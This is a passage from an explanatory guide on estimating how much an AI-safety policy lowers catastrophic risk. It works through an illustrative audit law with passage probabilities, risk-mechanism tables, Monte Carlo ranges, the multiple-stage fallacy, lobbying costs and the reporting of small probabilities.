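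Those percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. The simulation gave equal weight to every value of φ from 0 to 100% and every value of ξ from 0 to 99%, so on average, spending a year's GDP eliminated about half of the removable risk. Jones didn't derive these ranges from evidence about safety work. An analyst who thought that most safety spending achieves little would use lower values, and spending nothing would then be the best choice in many more of the draws.

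A shorter calculation in the paper depends on effectiveness in the same way. Jones suggests that 1% more spending would plausibly reduce the extinction risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying this ratio by a 1% risk and by the value of a remaining life, about 180 times a person's annual consumption, gives 1.8% of GDP. If spending were a tenth as effective, the answer would be 0.18%.

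The model can't show that a particular regulation would work, because the regulation's effectiveness is one of its inputs. An analyst could use it to decide how much an audit law is worth, but only after estimating how much risk the audits would remove.

### How a rule could lower or raise risk

Nobody has measured how much audits reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. An analyst can still list the ways audits might change that risk and estimate, for each one, how much of the risk from covered models it affects and how much it changes that part. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the audit law is in force as written.

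| Mechanism | Part of covered risk affected | Change in that part | Change in covered risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: auditors find dangers the developer missed | 12% | −50% | −6% |
| Deterrence: developers take more care because they expect an audit | 20% | −20% | −4% |
| Delay: there is more time to prepare before release | 100% | −1% | −1% |
| Information: audit results help the government act | 10% | −30% | −3% |
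| Relocation: developers move to places with weaker rules | 5% | +20% | +1% |
| Secrecy: developers hide models or test them less | 10% | +10% | +1% |
| False assurance: a pass makes people less careful | 4% | +25% | +1% |
| Racing: rivals cut corners to gain ground | 20% | +5% | +1% |
| **Total** | | | **−10%** |

The 12% for detection assumes that tests could reveal the source of 40% of the covered risk and that auditors would find 30% of what the developer had missed (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). The estimate then assumes that the developer's repairs remove half of the detected risk. Auditors with good access would find more than 30%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors extensive access inside AI companies, although mainly to check how the companies use their computing power.

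Deterrence can work even if auditors find nothing, because a developer may fix a problem before they arrive. Lifland and colleagues rely on a similar effect when they propose that companies reserve some computation for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that secretly used this computation to build more capable models would have to publish the work, which gives it a reason not to try. The 4% for deterrence may overlap with the estimate for audits, because a developer's extra precautions may remove the same dangers that auditors would otherwise have found.

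The figure for delay assumes, as before, that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, so an audit that takes five weeks would remove about 1%. This may be too high, since the developer can train its next model during those weeks. But a later release gives everyone else more time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that companies may have to pace development so that society has time "to harden" against new capabilities.

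Audit results help only if officials use them. The table assumes a 10% chance that they lead to action that lowers the risk by 30%. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the government learn to measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust its limits. The audit law would produce useful measurements, but officials would need power from another law or agency to act on many of them.

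This law is less likely to push developers abroad than one that covers only US-based companies, because it applies to any model offered to the US public. A developer would have to give up US customers to avoid it, so the table assumes that only 5% of the covered risk would move abroad.

Secrecy may be more likely because the audit law applies only before release. A company could keep its most capable model for its own use without having to let anyone outside examine it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring developers to register each version with an auditor and wait a set number of days before using it internally, except for safety tests. The post rejects a stricter rule that would also stop developers from training the next version during the wait, partly because they would then submit fewer versions for testing.

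Developers can also get around a threshold by changing whatever the law measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might appear to be within the limit. Under the audit law, a developer could similarly train a powerful model with slightly less than 10^26 operations.

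Audits can give false assurance because auditors have little established science to guide their judgments. Lifland and colleagues consider limits on assessed risk the best approach in principle, but warn that such assessments are subjective and therefore vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. A hospital or government agency may take fewer precautions with a model because it passed a poor audit.

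A regulation could either reduce or increase racing between AI companies. Axios describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to keep racing even if all would be safer slowing down. A law that delays every US developer equally could ease that pressure. But it could encourage Chinese companies to try to catch up, or US companies to rush to release models before the law takes effect.

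Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US development would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal them. An audit before release would have only part of this effect, because it would delay distillation from a model's public answers but wouldn't stop a thief from taking the model from the company's computers. The table's 1% increase in risk from racing is based on the assumption that the harmful effects slightly outweigh the helpful ones, and an analyst could reasonably estimate a decrease instead.

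Adding the percentages is approximate, because a danger that one mechanism removes is no longer there for another to reduce. Multiplying the remaining shares (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 1.01^4) gives a reduction of 9.8%, close to the 10% from adding. The difference would be larger if the mechanisms had larger effects. For example, two mechanisms that each removed half of the risk would add up to 100%, but together they would remove only 75%.

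### The effect of the audit law

In the previous worked case, the risk without the rule was 3.1%, an average over worlds with and without a warning shot. Covered models account for half of the catastrophic risk, and the mechanisms above avoid a tenth of that half. The effect of the audit law is therefore:

**3.1% × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.155 percentage points**

The reduction is 15.5 basis points, or about 1 in 645, which lowers the risk from 3.1% to 2.945%. The warning-shot example also assumed a reduction of one-twentieth. All three factors are illustrative, and they must refer to the same harm and deadline.

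The harmful mechanisms strongly affect the result, even though they look minor in the table. If each raised the covered risk by 3% instead of 1%, the total reduction would fall from 10% to 2%, and the effect of the law would fall from 0.155 to 0.031 percentage points. At 4% each, the law would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. An analyst who listed only the benefits would get a reduction of 14%, or 0.217 percentage points, and could not discover that the law might do harm.

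## Combining the two stages and their uncertainty

The invented audit law has an 11% chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 40% chance of being in force as written, and in force it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.155 percentage points. If these inputs are independent, the expected reduction in risk is:

**0.11 × 0.40 × 0.155 percentage points = 0.0068 percentage points**

That is 0.68 basis points, or about 1 in 15,000. The figure is small mainly because the law has a 4.4% chance of ever being in force as written. Both the figure and its inputs are illustrative.

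### When a warning shot affects both stages

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the inputs are uncorrelated. In the earlier warning-shot example they were correlated, because both the chance of passage and the risk were higher after a warning shot. The audit law removes a twentieth of the risk with or without a warning shot, so it reduces risk by eight times as much when the risk is 8% as when it is 1%.

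| | Warning shot | No warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 25% | 5% |
| Chance that it is in force, if it passes | 40% | 40% |
| Effect in force | 0.40 points | 0.05 points |
| Expected reduction in this world | 4.0 basis points | 0.1 basis points |

Weighting the last row by the chance of each world gives 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.27 basis points, or about 1 in 7,900. This is nearly double the first answer, although the average chance of passage is still 11% and the average effect is still 0.155 points. The general rule is:

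**average of (passage × effect) = average passage × average effect + covariance**

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A forecaster can get the same answer by replacing the law's average effect in all worlds with its average effect in the worlds where Congress passes it, which is 29 basis points.

About 94% of the expected benefit now comes from scenarios with a warning shot. Enforcement might also depend on a warning shot. If the law had a 50% chance of being in force after a warning shot and a 20% chance without one, the average chance across the cases where it passes would still be about 40%, but the expected reduction in risk would rise to 1.5 basis points.

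### When stricter bills pass less often

Dependence can also lower the result. Suppose a forecaster is asked about "a federal audit law" with no further details, and thinks its sponsors are equally likely to settle on a weak version or a strong one. If it passes, either version has a 40% chance of being in force.

| | Weak version | Strong version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 20% | 2% | 11% |
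| Effect in force | 0.03 points | 0.28 points | 0.155 points |
| Expected reduction | 0.24 basis points | 0.22 basis points | 0.23 basis points |

The three averages are the same as before, but the answer is now 0.23 basis points, rather than 0.68 or 1.27, only because passage and effect are related differently.

A worse mistake is to combine the weak version's chance of passage with the strong version's effect, which gives 2.2 basis points, about ten times too high. This is easy to do by accident, for example by pairing a crowd forecast on a broad question with an expert's estimate for an ambitious bill. The audit law's resolution criteria prevent most of this by specifying what the law must contain, but they don't specify the safety standard a model must meet, and a lax standard would be easier for Congress to pass.

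### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Research on catastrophic AI risk usually conveys uncertainty through discussion or a choice of scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. One way to make the uncertainty explicit is a Monte Carlo simulation like Jones's, in which each draw picks a random value for each input and multiplies the values together.

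Splitting the audit law's effect into its three factors gives five inputs. Each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its value follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that could plausibly be a third of the best guess or three times as large.

| Input | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 11% | 2.7%–27% |
| Chance of being in force, if passed | 40% | 21%–67% |
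| Risk without the rule | 3.1% | 0.4%–9.7% |
| Share of risk from covered models | 50% | 29%–78% |
| Reduction in covered risk | 10% | 1.2%–31% |

A few draws exceed 100%, and the simulation counts them as 100%. With independent inputs and enough draws, the mean settles at about 0.68 basis points and the median at 0.18, with 90% of results between 0.01 and 2.6. A thousand draws would give a standard error of about 12% on the mean, and 100,000 would give about 1%.

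The mean is unchanged because the inputs are independent, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The simulation adds the spread, which indicates how far the estimate might change if the forecaster learned more.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

Suppose an uncertain factor is equally likely to double a result or halve it. The median result doesn't change, but the mean rises by a quarter, because the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Four such factors would make the mean 2.4 times the median. In the audit simulation, only about one draw in five exceeds the mean, and the top 5% of draws account for half of it.

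An analyst therefore has to know whether an expert's "best guess" is a mean or a median. If the central figures in the table were medians and the ranges were equally wide in proportion, the mean reduction would be about 2.5 basis points, almost four times as high.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied this kind of simulation to the risk that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. In a survey, 42 people gave probabilities for six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, about 5% were 50% or higher, and their geometric mean was 1.6%.

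Bates explains that low and high draws don't cancel out. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and a final step at 100% can't raise that. The point about the spread is sound, but 1.6% is the wrong figure for calculating expected risk reduction. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the chance of a catastrophe is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the two is 2%. In an online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another defended the geometric mean of odds as a default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, which is a different task.

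### Allowing for a law that backfires

A lognormal value can't be negative, so the simulation above leaves out the possibility that the audit law increases risk. A forecaster can include it by replacing the last input with two possibilities: for example, an 80% chance that audits lower the covered risk, by 14% on average, and a 20% chance that they raise it, by 6% on average. The average reduction is 0.8 × 14% − 0.2 × 6% = 10%, so the mean result barely changes. But a fifth of the draws are now negative, and the median falls to about 0.15 basis points.

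The research organization Rethink Priorities has a model for comparing charitable projects that randomly draws whether key events happen, instead of multiplying by their probabilities. With this method, the audit law would have no effect in 95.6% of draws because it would not be in force, would lower risk in 3.5% and would raise it in 0.9%. The mean would be the same as before, but the median would be zero, which better represents the likely result of a single campaign.

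How likely does a rule have to be to work before it is worth having? *CENTRY* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring and regulating AI risk, proves a theorem of this kind. Expected risk is sure to fall if the chance that a regulatory action works exceeds:

**harm if it fails ÷ (harm if it fails + benefit if it works)**

For the audit law this is 6 ÷ (6 + 14), or 30%. The paper stresses that the chance of working is a fact about the world that needs its own evidence, which a system's skill at prediction doesn't provide.

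The chance that a law backfires may depend on whether there is a warning shot. If a law passed in haste after a crisis were as likely to raise the covered risk as to lower it, the average reduction after a warning shot would be 4% instead of 10%, and the estimate of 1.27 basis points would fall to 0.55. Rethink Priorities warns that unmodeled correlations of this sort could reverse its results. When its model allowed for a very long future, 150,000 draws were too few to determine whether a project to reduce existential risk had a positive or negative average effect, and it took billions to do so.

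A model's uncertainty range doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, which matters most when the probability is tiny. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the audit model omits something important and that the law, if in force, would raise total risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction then drops from 0.68 to 0.43 basis points.

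### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest test is to move one input at a time to each end of its range while holding the others at their means. A second measure is each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of the result. The table shows both for the first simulation, with results in basis points.

| Input | Result at low end | Result at high end | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
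| Chance of passage | 0.17 | 1.7 | 18% |
| Chance of being in force | 0.36 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Risk without the rule | 0.08 | 2.1 | 37% |
| Share from covered models | 0.40 | 1.1 | 3% |
| Reduction in covered risk | 0.08 | 2.1 | 37% |

A perfect forecast of whether Congress will pass the bill would remove less than a fifth of the spread in the combined estimate. For someone choosing between two audit bills, the reduction in covered risk deserves the most work, because the risk without the rule is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison. That risk does matter when comparing AI policy with another cause.

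Sometimes no single input accounts for most of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) simulated nine kinds of AI-assisted attack at three levels of AI capability. For each of four risk factors, it measured how much the distribution of total risk would change if that factor were known. All four contributed about equally, so research on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. The range of estimated risk also widened as AI capability increased for almost every kind of attack.

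Forecasters can also look for the future event whose outcome would change the estimate most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would shift their views on AI risk. The researchers scored each question by its "value of information" about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For the audit law, an obvious candidate is whether a warning shot happens, since the answer would move the estimate from 1.27 basis points to either 4.0 or 0.1.

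### Rebuilding a campaign estimate with ranges

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, the source of the 1-in-5,000 estimate for one seat in Congress, Neyman also estimated the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning. Neyman assumed that $300 of campaign spending gains one vote, three times a typical figure because New York is expensive. An extra $300,000 would then bring in 1,000 votes, which Neyman gave a 1.6% chance of deciding the primary, so each percentage point would cost about $190,000. Neyman then doubled the value of early donations because they attract endorsements and other donors, and took off 10% because opponents might raise more in response. These adjustments lowered the cost to about $105,000 per point for donations made in 2025 after the campaign's first day.

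*Epistemic Spot Check* (Dickens, 2025) rebuilt the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with ranges. The model has seven inputs, and Dickens replaced most of Neyman's single numbers with intervals. Dickens thought the structure was very reasonable and agreed with most of the values, though the 10% discount for opponents' fundraising seemed too low.

| | 50% interval for the cost of one point | High end ÷ low end |
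|---|---|---|
| Neyman | About $49,000–$210,000 | 4.3 |
| Dickens | $36,000–$380,000 | 11 |

The midpoint on a multiplicative scale rose only slightly, from about $101,000 to $117,000. The interval widened because Neyman had apparently judged the final range directly, while Dickens calculated it from the uncertainty in each input. Most of the width comes from the cost of a vote, for which Dickens's 50% interval spans a factor of ten. In 15 minutes of searching, Dickens found one study that implied $145 per vote and another that implied an implausibly low figure. Dickens suggested that spending five to ten more hours on this input would improve the model most.

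As Dickens points out, that advice applies to a model that stops at the election. The value of having Bores in Congress is even less certain, since one of its factors alone could move the answer from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000, a 25-fold range. A donor who cares about the final reduction in risk would learn more by refining the estimate of that value.

### How many steps to use

A forecaster can make an event seem as unlikely as they want by splitting the forecast into steps. Suppose someone gives the audit law a 90% chance of being introduced, then 60% for a hearing, 50% for committee approval, 50% for a House vote, 70% for winning it, 40% for passing the Senate and 50% for the president's signature. None of these looks unreasonable, but their product is 1.9%, far below 11%.

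Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes three causes of this error. People forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. All three apply to the seven steps above. In the 118th Congress, 99% of the bills that passed both chambers became law, partly because Congress seldom finishes a bill that the president will block. The probability of a signature at that stage is therefore well above 50%, even with a reluctant president. An audit rule could also skip the hearing and the committee vote if it were part of a defense bill.

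Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's estimates for the last two hurdles implied 25%. Each success was evidence that Silver had misjudged Trump's support, so the chance of Trump clearing a later hurdle, given that he had cleared the earlier ones, should have been higher than 50%.

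Jeff Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) to Yudkowsky, who had also attacked his many-step estimate about cryonics. Each of Kaufman's probabilities assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, as Yudkowsky required. Kaufman added that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive steps to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and do much better than by guessing the total. Listing steps also counters the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also recommends splitting a complex scenario into questions that assessors can answer with numbers.

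Bates also asked survey respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, which gives a little evidence on the size of the error. Their direct answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the steps. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The estimates from the steps were therefore about a fifth to a quarter lower. Part of that gap may come from multiplying averages, since people who give a high probability for one step may tend to give high ones for the others.

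A useful check is to apply the same steps to a case that should get a high probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten events, and argues that this method doesn't force every result toward zero because it gives about 41% for 2100. But a framework can pass this test and still use probabilities that are too low for the earlier date, and a forecast below 1% for 2043 looks much too low after the progress of the past three years.

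*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which is to list many alternative routes. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each is 2%, the combined chance is only 18%.

Using too few steps can also mislead. A forecaster who went straight from passage to effect, without asking whether the law would be in force, would get 1.7 basis points for the audit law instead of 0.68. A step is worth estimating separately if separate evidence bears on it, as court challenges and enforcement bear on whether the audit law would be in force. Hearings and committee votes mostly reflect the same political support, so a forecaster can usually treat them as one step.

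### ControlAI's 10%

In April 2026, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), published a fundraising post by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". The post, now titled *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, also estimated the chance of a ban at about 30% with $500 million a year.

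According to a footnote, the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling, and ControlAI faced six barriers. It would have to keep a good internal culture while growing fast. Its estimates of things like advertising reach per dollar would have to hold, and it would have to prove its approach at that scale and keep raising money. The issue would have to become one of the ten most prominent in the US and two or three other major countries, and governments would have to act on a sound understanding of it. Finally, the major powers would have to agree to a ban, or a coalition would have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

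One reader objected that the footnote was the only argument for the headline, and that the post didn't explain why the larger budget would give 30% instead of 3% or 0.3%. Another said that a claim based on forecasting skill needed a forecasting record, such as annual reports with past predictions of costs and results. Others replied that people often use rough probabilities to express confidence, and that demanding a record would favor those with time to build one on prediction sites.

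The authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and had each arrived at about 10% and 30%. One had started by estimating the chance of overcoming each barrier, assuming success at the earlier ones, but stopped for fear that adding barriers would push the total down arbitrarily. This author then used a gut estimate, which was somewhat lower than it would have been without the exercise. The authors defended the original title but changed it, and the first critic withdrew a downvote.

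The worry about adding barriers was reasonable, but abandoning the calculation also made it harder to see what the 10% requires. Six barriers give 10% if the chance of clearing each is about 68%, and only 3% if it is 56%. If the first five each had a 90% chance, the last would need a 17% chance to give 10% overall. A reader who thinks the US and China have a 2% chance of agreeing, even after a successful campaign, can see where they disagree with the estimate. The match between the two guesses is weak support because the people who made them work together and share the same evidence.

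The 10% is also only the chance of a ban with the money, whereas a donor needs to know how much the money changes that chance. The post gives "the next few years" as the expected time to success, so the cost might be $150 million or more. Some readers also feared that telling governments how powerful superintelligence could be would start an arms race. If they are right, a campaign that fails to win a ban could increase risk.

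### The value of one more percentage point

The value of a law and the value of a campaign for it can differ by a factor of a hundred. For the audit law with independent stages:

| What happens | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| The law is certain to be in force | 15.5 basis points |
| The law is certain to pass | 6.2 basis points |
| The law has an 11% chance of passing | 0.68 basis points |
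| A campaign raises that chance from 11% to 12% | 0.062 basis points |

A donor who pays for the campaign should count only the last row, which is about 1 in 160,000. The extra point is worth 0.16 basis points if there is a warning shot and 0.02 if there isn't. Having a good bill drafted before a crisis could therefore do more than lobbying for the same bill in a quiet year.

Research on lobbying suggests that changing a bill's chance of passing by even one percentage point is expensive. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, according to Kang's summary (2015), partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. A single group with no rivals would have had to spend $3 million or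 more to change the chance by 1.2 points. Lobbying still paid, with average returns of 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. At $2.5 million a point, the audit campaign would cost about $40 million per basis point of risk reduction, and more if opponents responded.

The effect can be much larger for one prominent bill. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, as EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports. The bill failed in 2010. Companies that expected to gain from it spent more on lobbying, but those that expected to lose were more effective. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* puts the expected cost to society of the 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies that the law itself would have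 been worth about $460 billion, or $4.6 billion per percentage point.

ControlAI was asked whether its estimate allowed for a stronger industry response. It said that AI companies were already spending on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars and would spend more regardless. ControlAI's figures also imply that returns fall steeply as spending grows. If a ban has no chance of passing without a campaign, the first $50 million a year raises the chance by ten percentage points, at $5 million per point, and the next $450 million adds 20 points, at $22.5 million per point. A donor who assumed $5 million per point when giving to an already well-funded campaign would overstate the gift's effect more than fourfold.

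The price of a point also changes as a vote approaches. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, which Neyman wrote six months after the first post, reports a higher chance that a small number of votes would decide the race. A closer race makes each extra vote more valuable, even if the value of winning the seat hasn't changed.

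## Reporting the estimate and checking it

The estimate for the audit law has several parts, and a summary that quotes only one of them can mislead. An advocate might write:

> A new analysis finds that mandatory audits would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by 10%. With momentum building in Congress, passage is a real possibility.

The 10% reduction in the worked example applies only to the half of the risk that comes from covered models, and only if the law is in force. After allowing for the chance that the law passes and takes effect as written, the expected cut in total risk is about 0.2%, so the advocate's figure is about 45 times too high. "A real possibility" could mean almost anything, and the summary omits how large a catastrophe is and by when it might happen. Headlines have little room for such details, which is partly why readers objected to the 10% in the title of ControlAI's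 post.

An opponent could mislead readers too, by writing that the law "would lower the risk by just 0.007 percentage points". That figure is small mainly because the law probably won't pass, which is no reason for a legislator to vote against it.

A fairer summary would be longer. Its definition of catastrophe, like its numbers, is illustrative:

> As of December 5, 2026, the federal audit law has an 11% chance of passing by the end of 2028 (90% range: 3% to 27%). If it passes, it has a 40% chance of taking effect as written (21% to 67%). In force, it would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event before 2039 in which AI causes at least 1 million deaths, from 3.1% to about 2.9%. The average reduction is 0.155 percentage points (median: 0.05, 90% range: 0.005 to 0.6). Together, these figures give an average reduction of 0.68 basis points, or about 1 in 15,000 (median: 0.18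 basis points, 90% range: 0.01 to 2.6). The passage estimate starts from the record of past bills. The effect estimate is a judgment, because no data link audits to catastrophes, and its range leaves out a chance of about 20% that audits would raise the risk. The combined figure assumes that whatever helps the law pass does not also make AI more dangerous. If a serious AI accident would do both, the average is nearer 1.3 basis points. A committee vote for the law or a serious AI accident would raise the estimate, and a year without a law would lower it.

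Reporting each stage separately lets readers substitute their own numbers. Someone who thinks the law has only a 5% chance of passing can multiply 0.05 × 0.40 × 15.5 and get 0.31 basis points. The ranges matter because single numbers from experts can be very far off. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' point forecasts vary widely and that their errors are fat-tailed, meaning huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Averaging more of these forecasts may not bring the result closer to a stable value.

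The date of an estimate matters because forecasts can change quickly. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's forecast rose from 34% on December 15, 2021, to 45% on January 28, 2022, and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24.

Forecasters who say what would change their estimate also let readers check it, because today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. The audit law estimate passes this test, because the 1.3 basis points in the summary is the weighted average of the results with and without a warning shot. Hickman describes someone whose estimate fails it. This person puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 after an AI-enabled cyberattack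 that shut down the US power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. The attack scenario alone adds 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the average, so the starting estimate should have been at least ten times higher.

Readers also need to know which people or AI models made each forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions.

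### Words and numbers

Forecasters often use words such as "unlikely" to avoid seeming too precise, but readers then have to guess the probability. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies of how people interpret such words. The table compares its averages with the official scales of the US intelligence community and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| | "Very unlikely" | "Unlikely" |
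|---|---|---|
| Average reader | About 12% | About 20% |
| US intelligence scale | 5%–20% | 20%–45% |
| IPCC scale | 0%–10% | 0%–33% |

An 11% chance of passage is therefore "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Neither scale is fine enough to show the effect of the audit law. The intelligence scale, for example, uses "almost no chance" for anything from 1% to 5%, which covers both the 3.1% risk without the law and the 2.9% risk with it.

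People interpret some probability words less consistently than others. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe. An "unlikely" catastrophe may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" bill, even if the forecaster meant 10% for both. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that people interpret consistently enough for a standard scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One of the five is "possible", although an earlier review of 20 studies had singled it out as the word on which people disagreed.

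Printing a key that translates probability words into numbers helps only partly. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made different decisions after seeing words than after seeing numbers when the likelihood was medium or high, even when they translated the words into the intended number.

Numbers don't show how much evidence is behind them. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that the chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. The essay says readers should ask about the evidence separately. A two-stage report can give them this information upfront by saying, for instance, that the 4% starting point for passage is based on thousands of past bills, while the 10% reduction in covered risk is based on judgment alone.

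### Very small probabilities

People's estimates of rare events can change enormously depending on how a survey asks for them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI.

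The institute then gave the same people a list of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million for any cause, and by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

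The second survey also added the list of examples, so the switch from percentages to odds may not explain the whole drop. When the institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the same test on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway.

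Example probabilities can also improve an answer. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Morris explains that people usually ignore very small probabilities but overweight them when asked to consider them. One commenter on Morris's post suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number.

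In a two-stage estimate, calculating a tiny probability from larger ones is safer than asking for it directly, because few people have an intuitive sense of a 1 in 15,000 chance. Reporting the effect as a share of the risk also helps. If the way the question was asked made the 3.1% risk estimate ten times too high, the estimated reduction of 15.5 basis points would also be ten times too high, but the audit law would still remove a twentieth of the risk.

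Ord and colleagues illustrate their warning about flawed arguments with calculations of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, but it applies to any very small result, such as a claim that a campaign reduces risk by 1 in 160,000.

### The objection to AI extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic with past cases, a tested theory or a good forecasting record, but that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

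Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reference classes proposed for human extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because those cases give no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. By contrast, insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and forecasters can compare even a country leaving the eurozone to other broken agreements.

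Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a modern global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

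Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and the tournament's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer.

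A forecasting record can't, in practice, show whether a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, both would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

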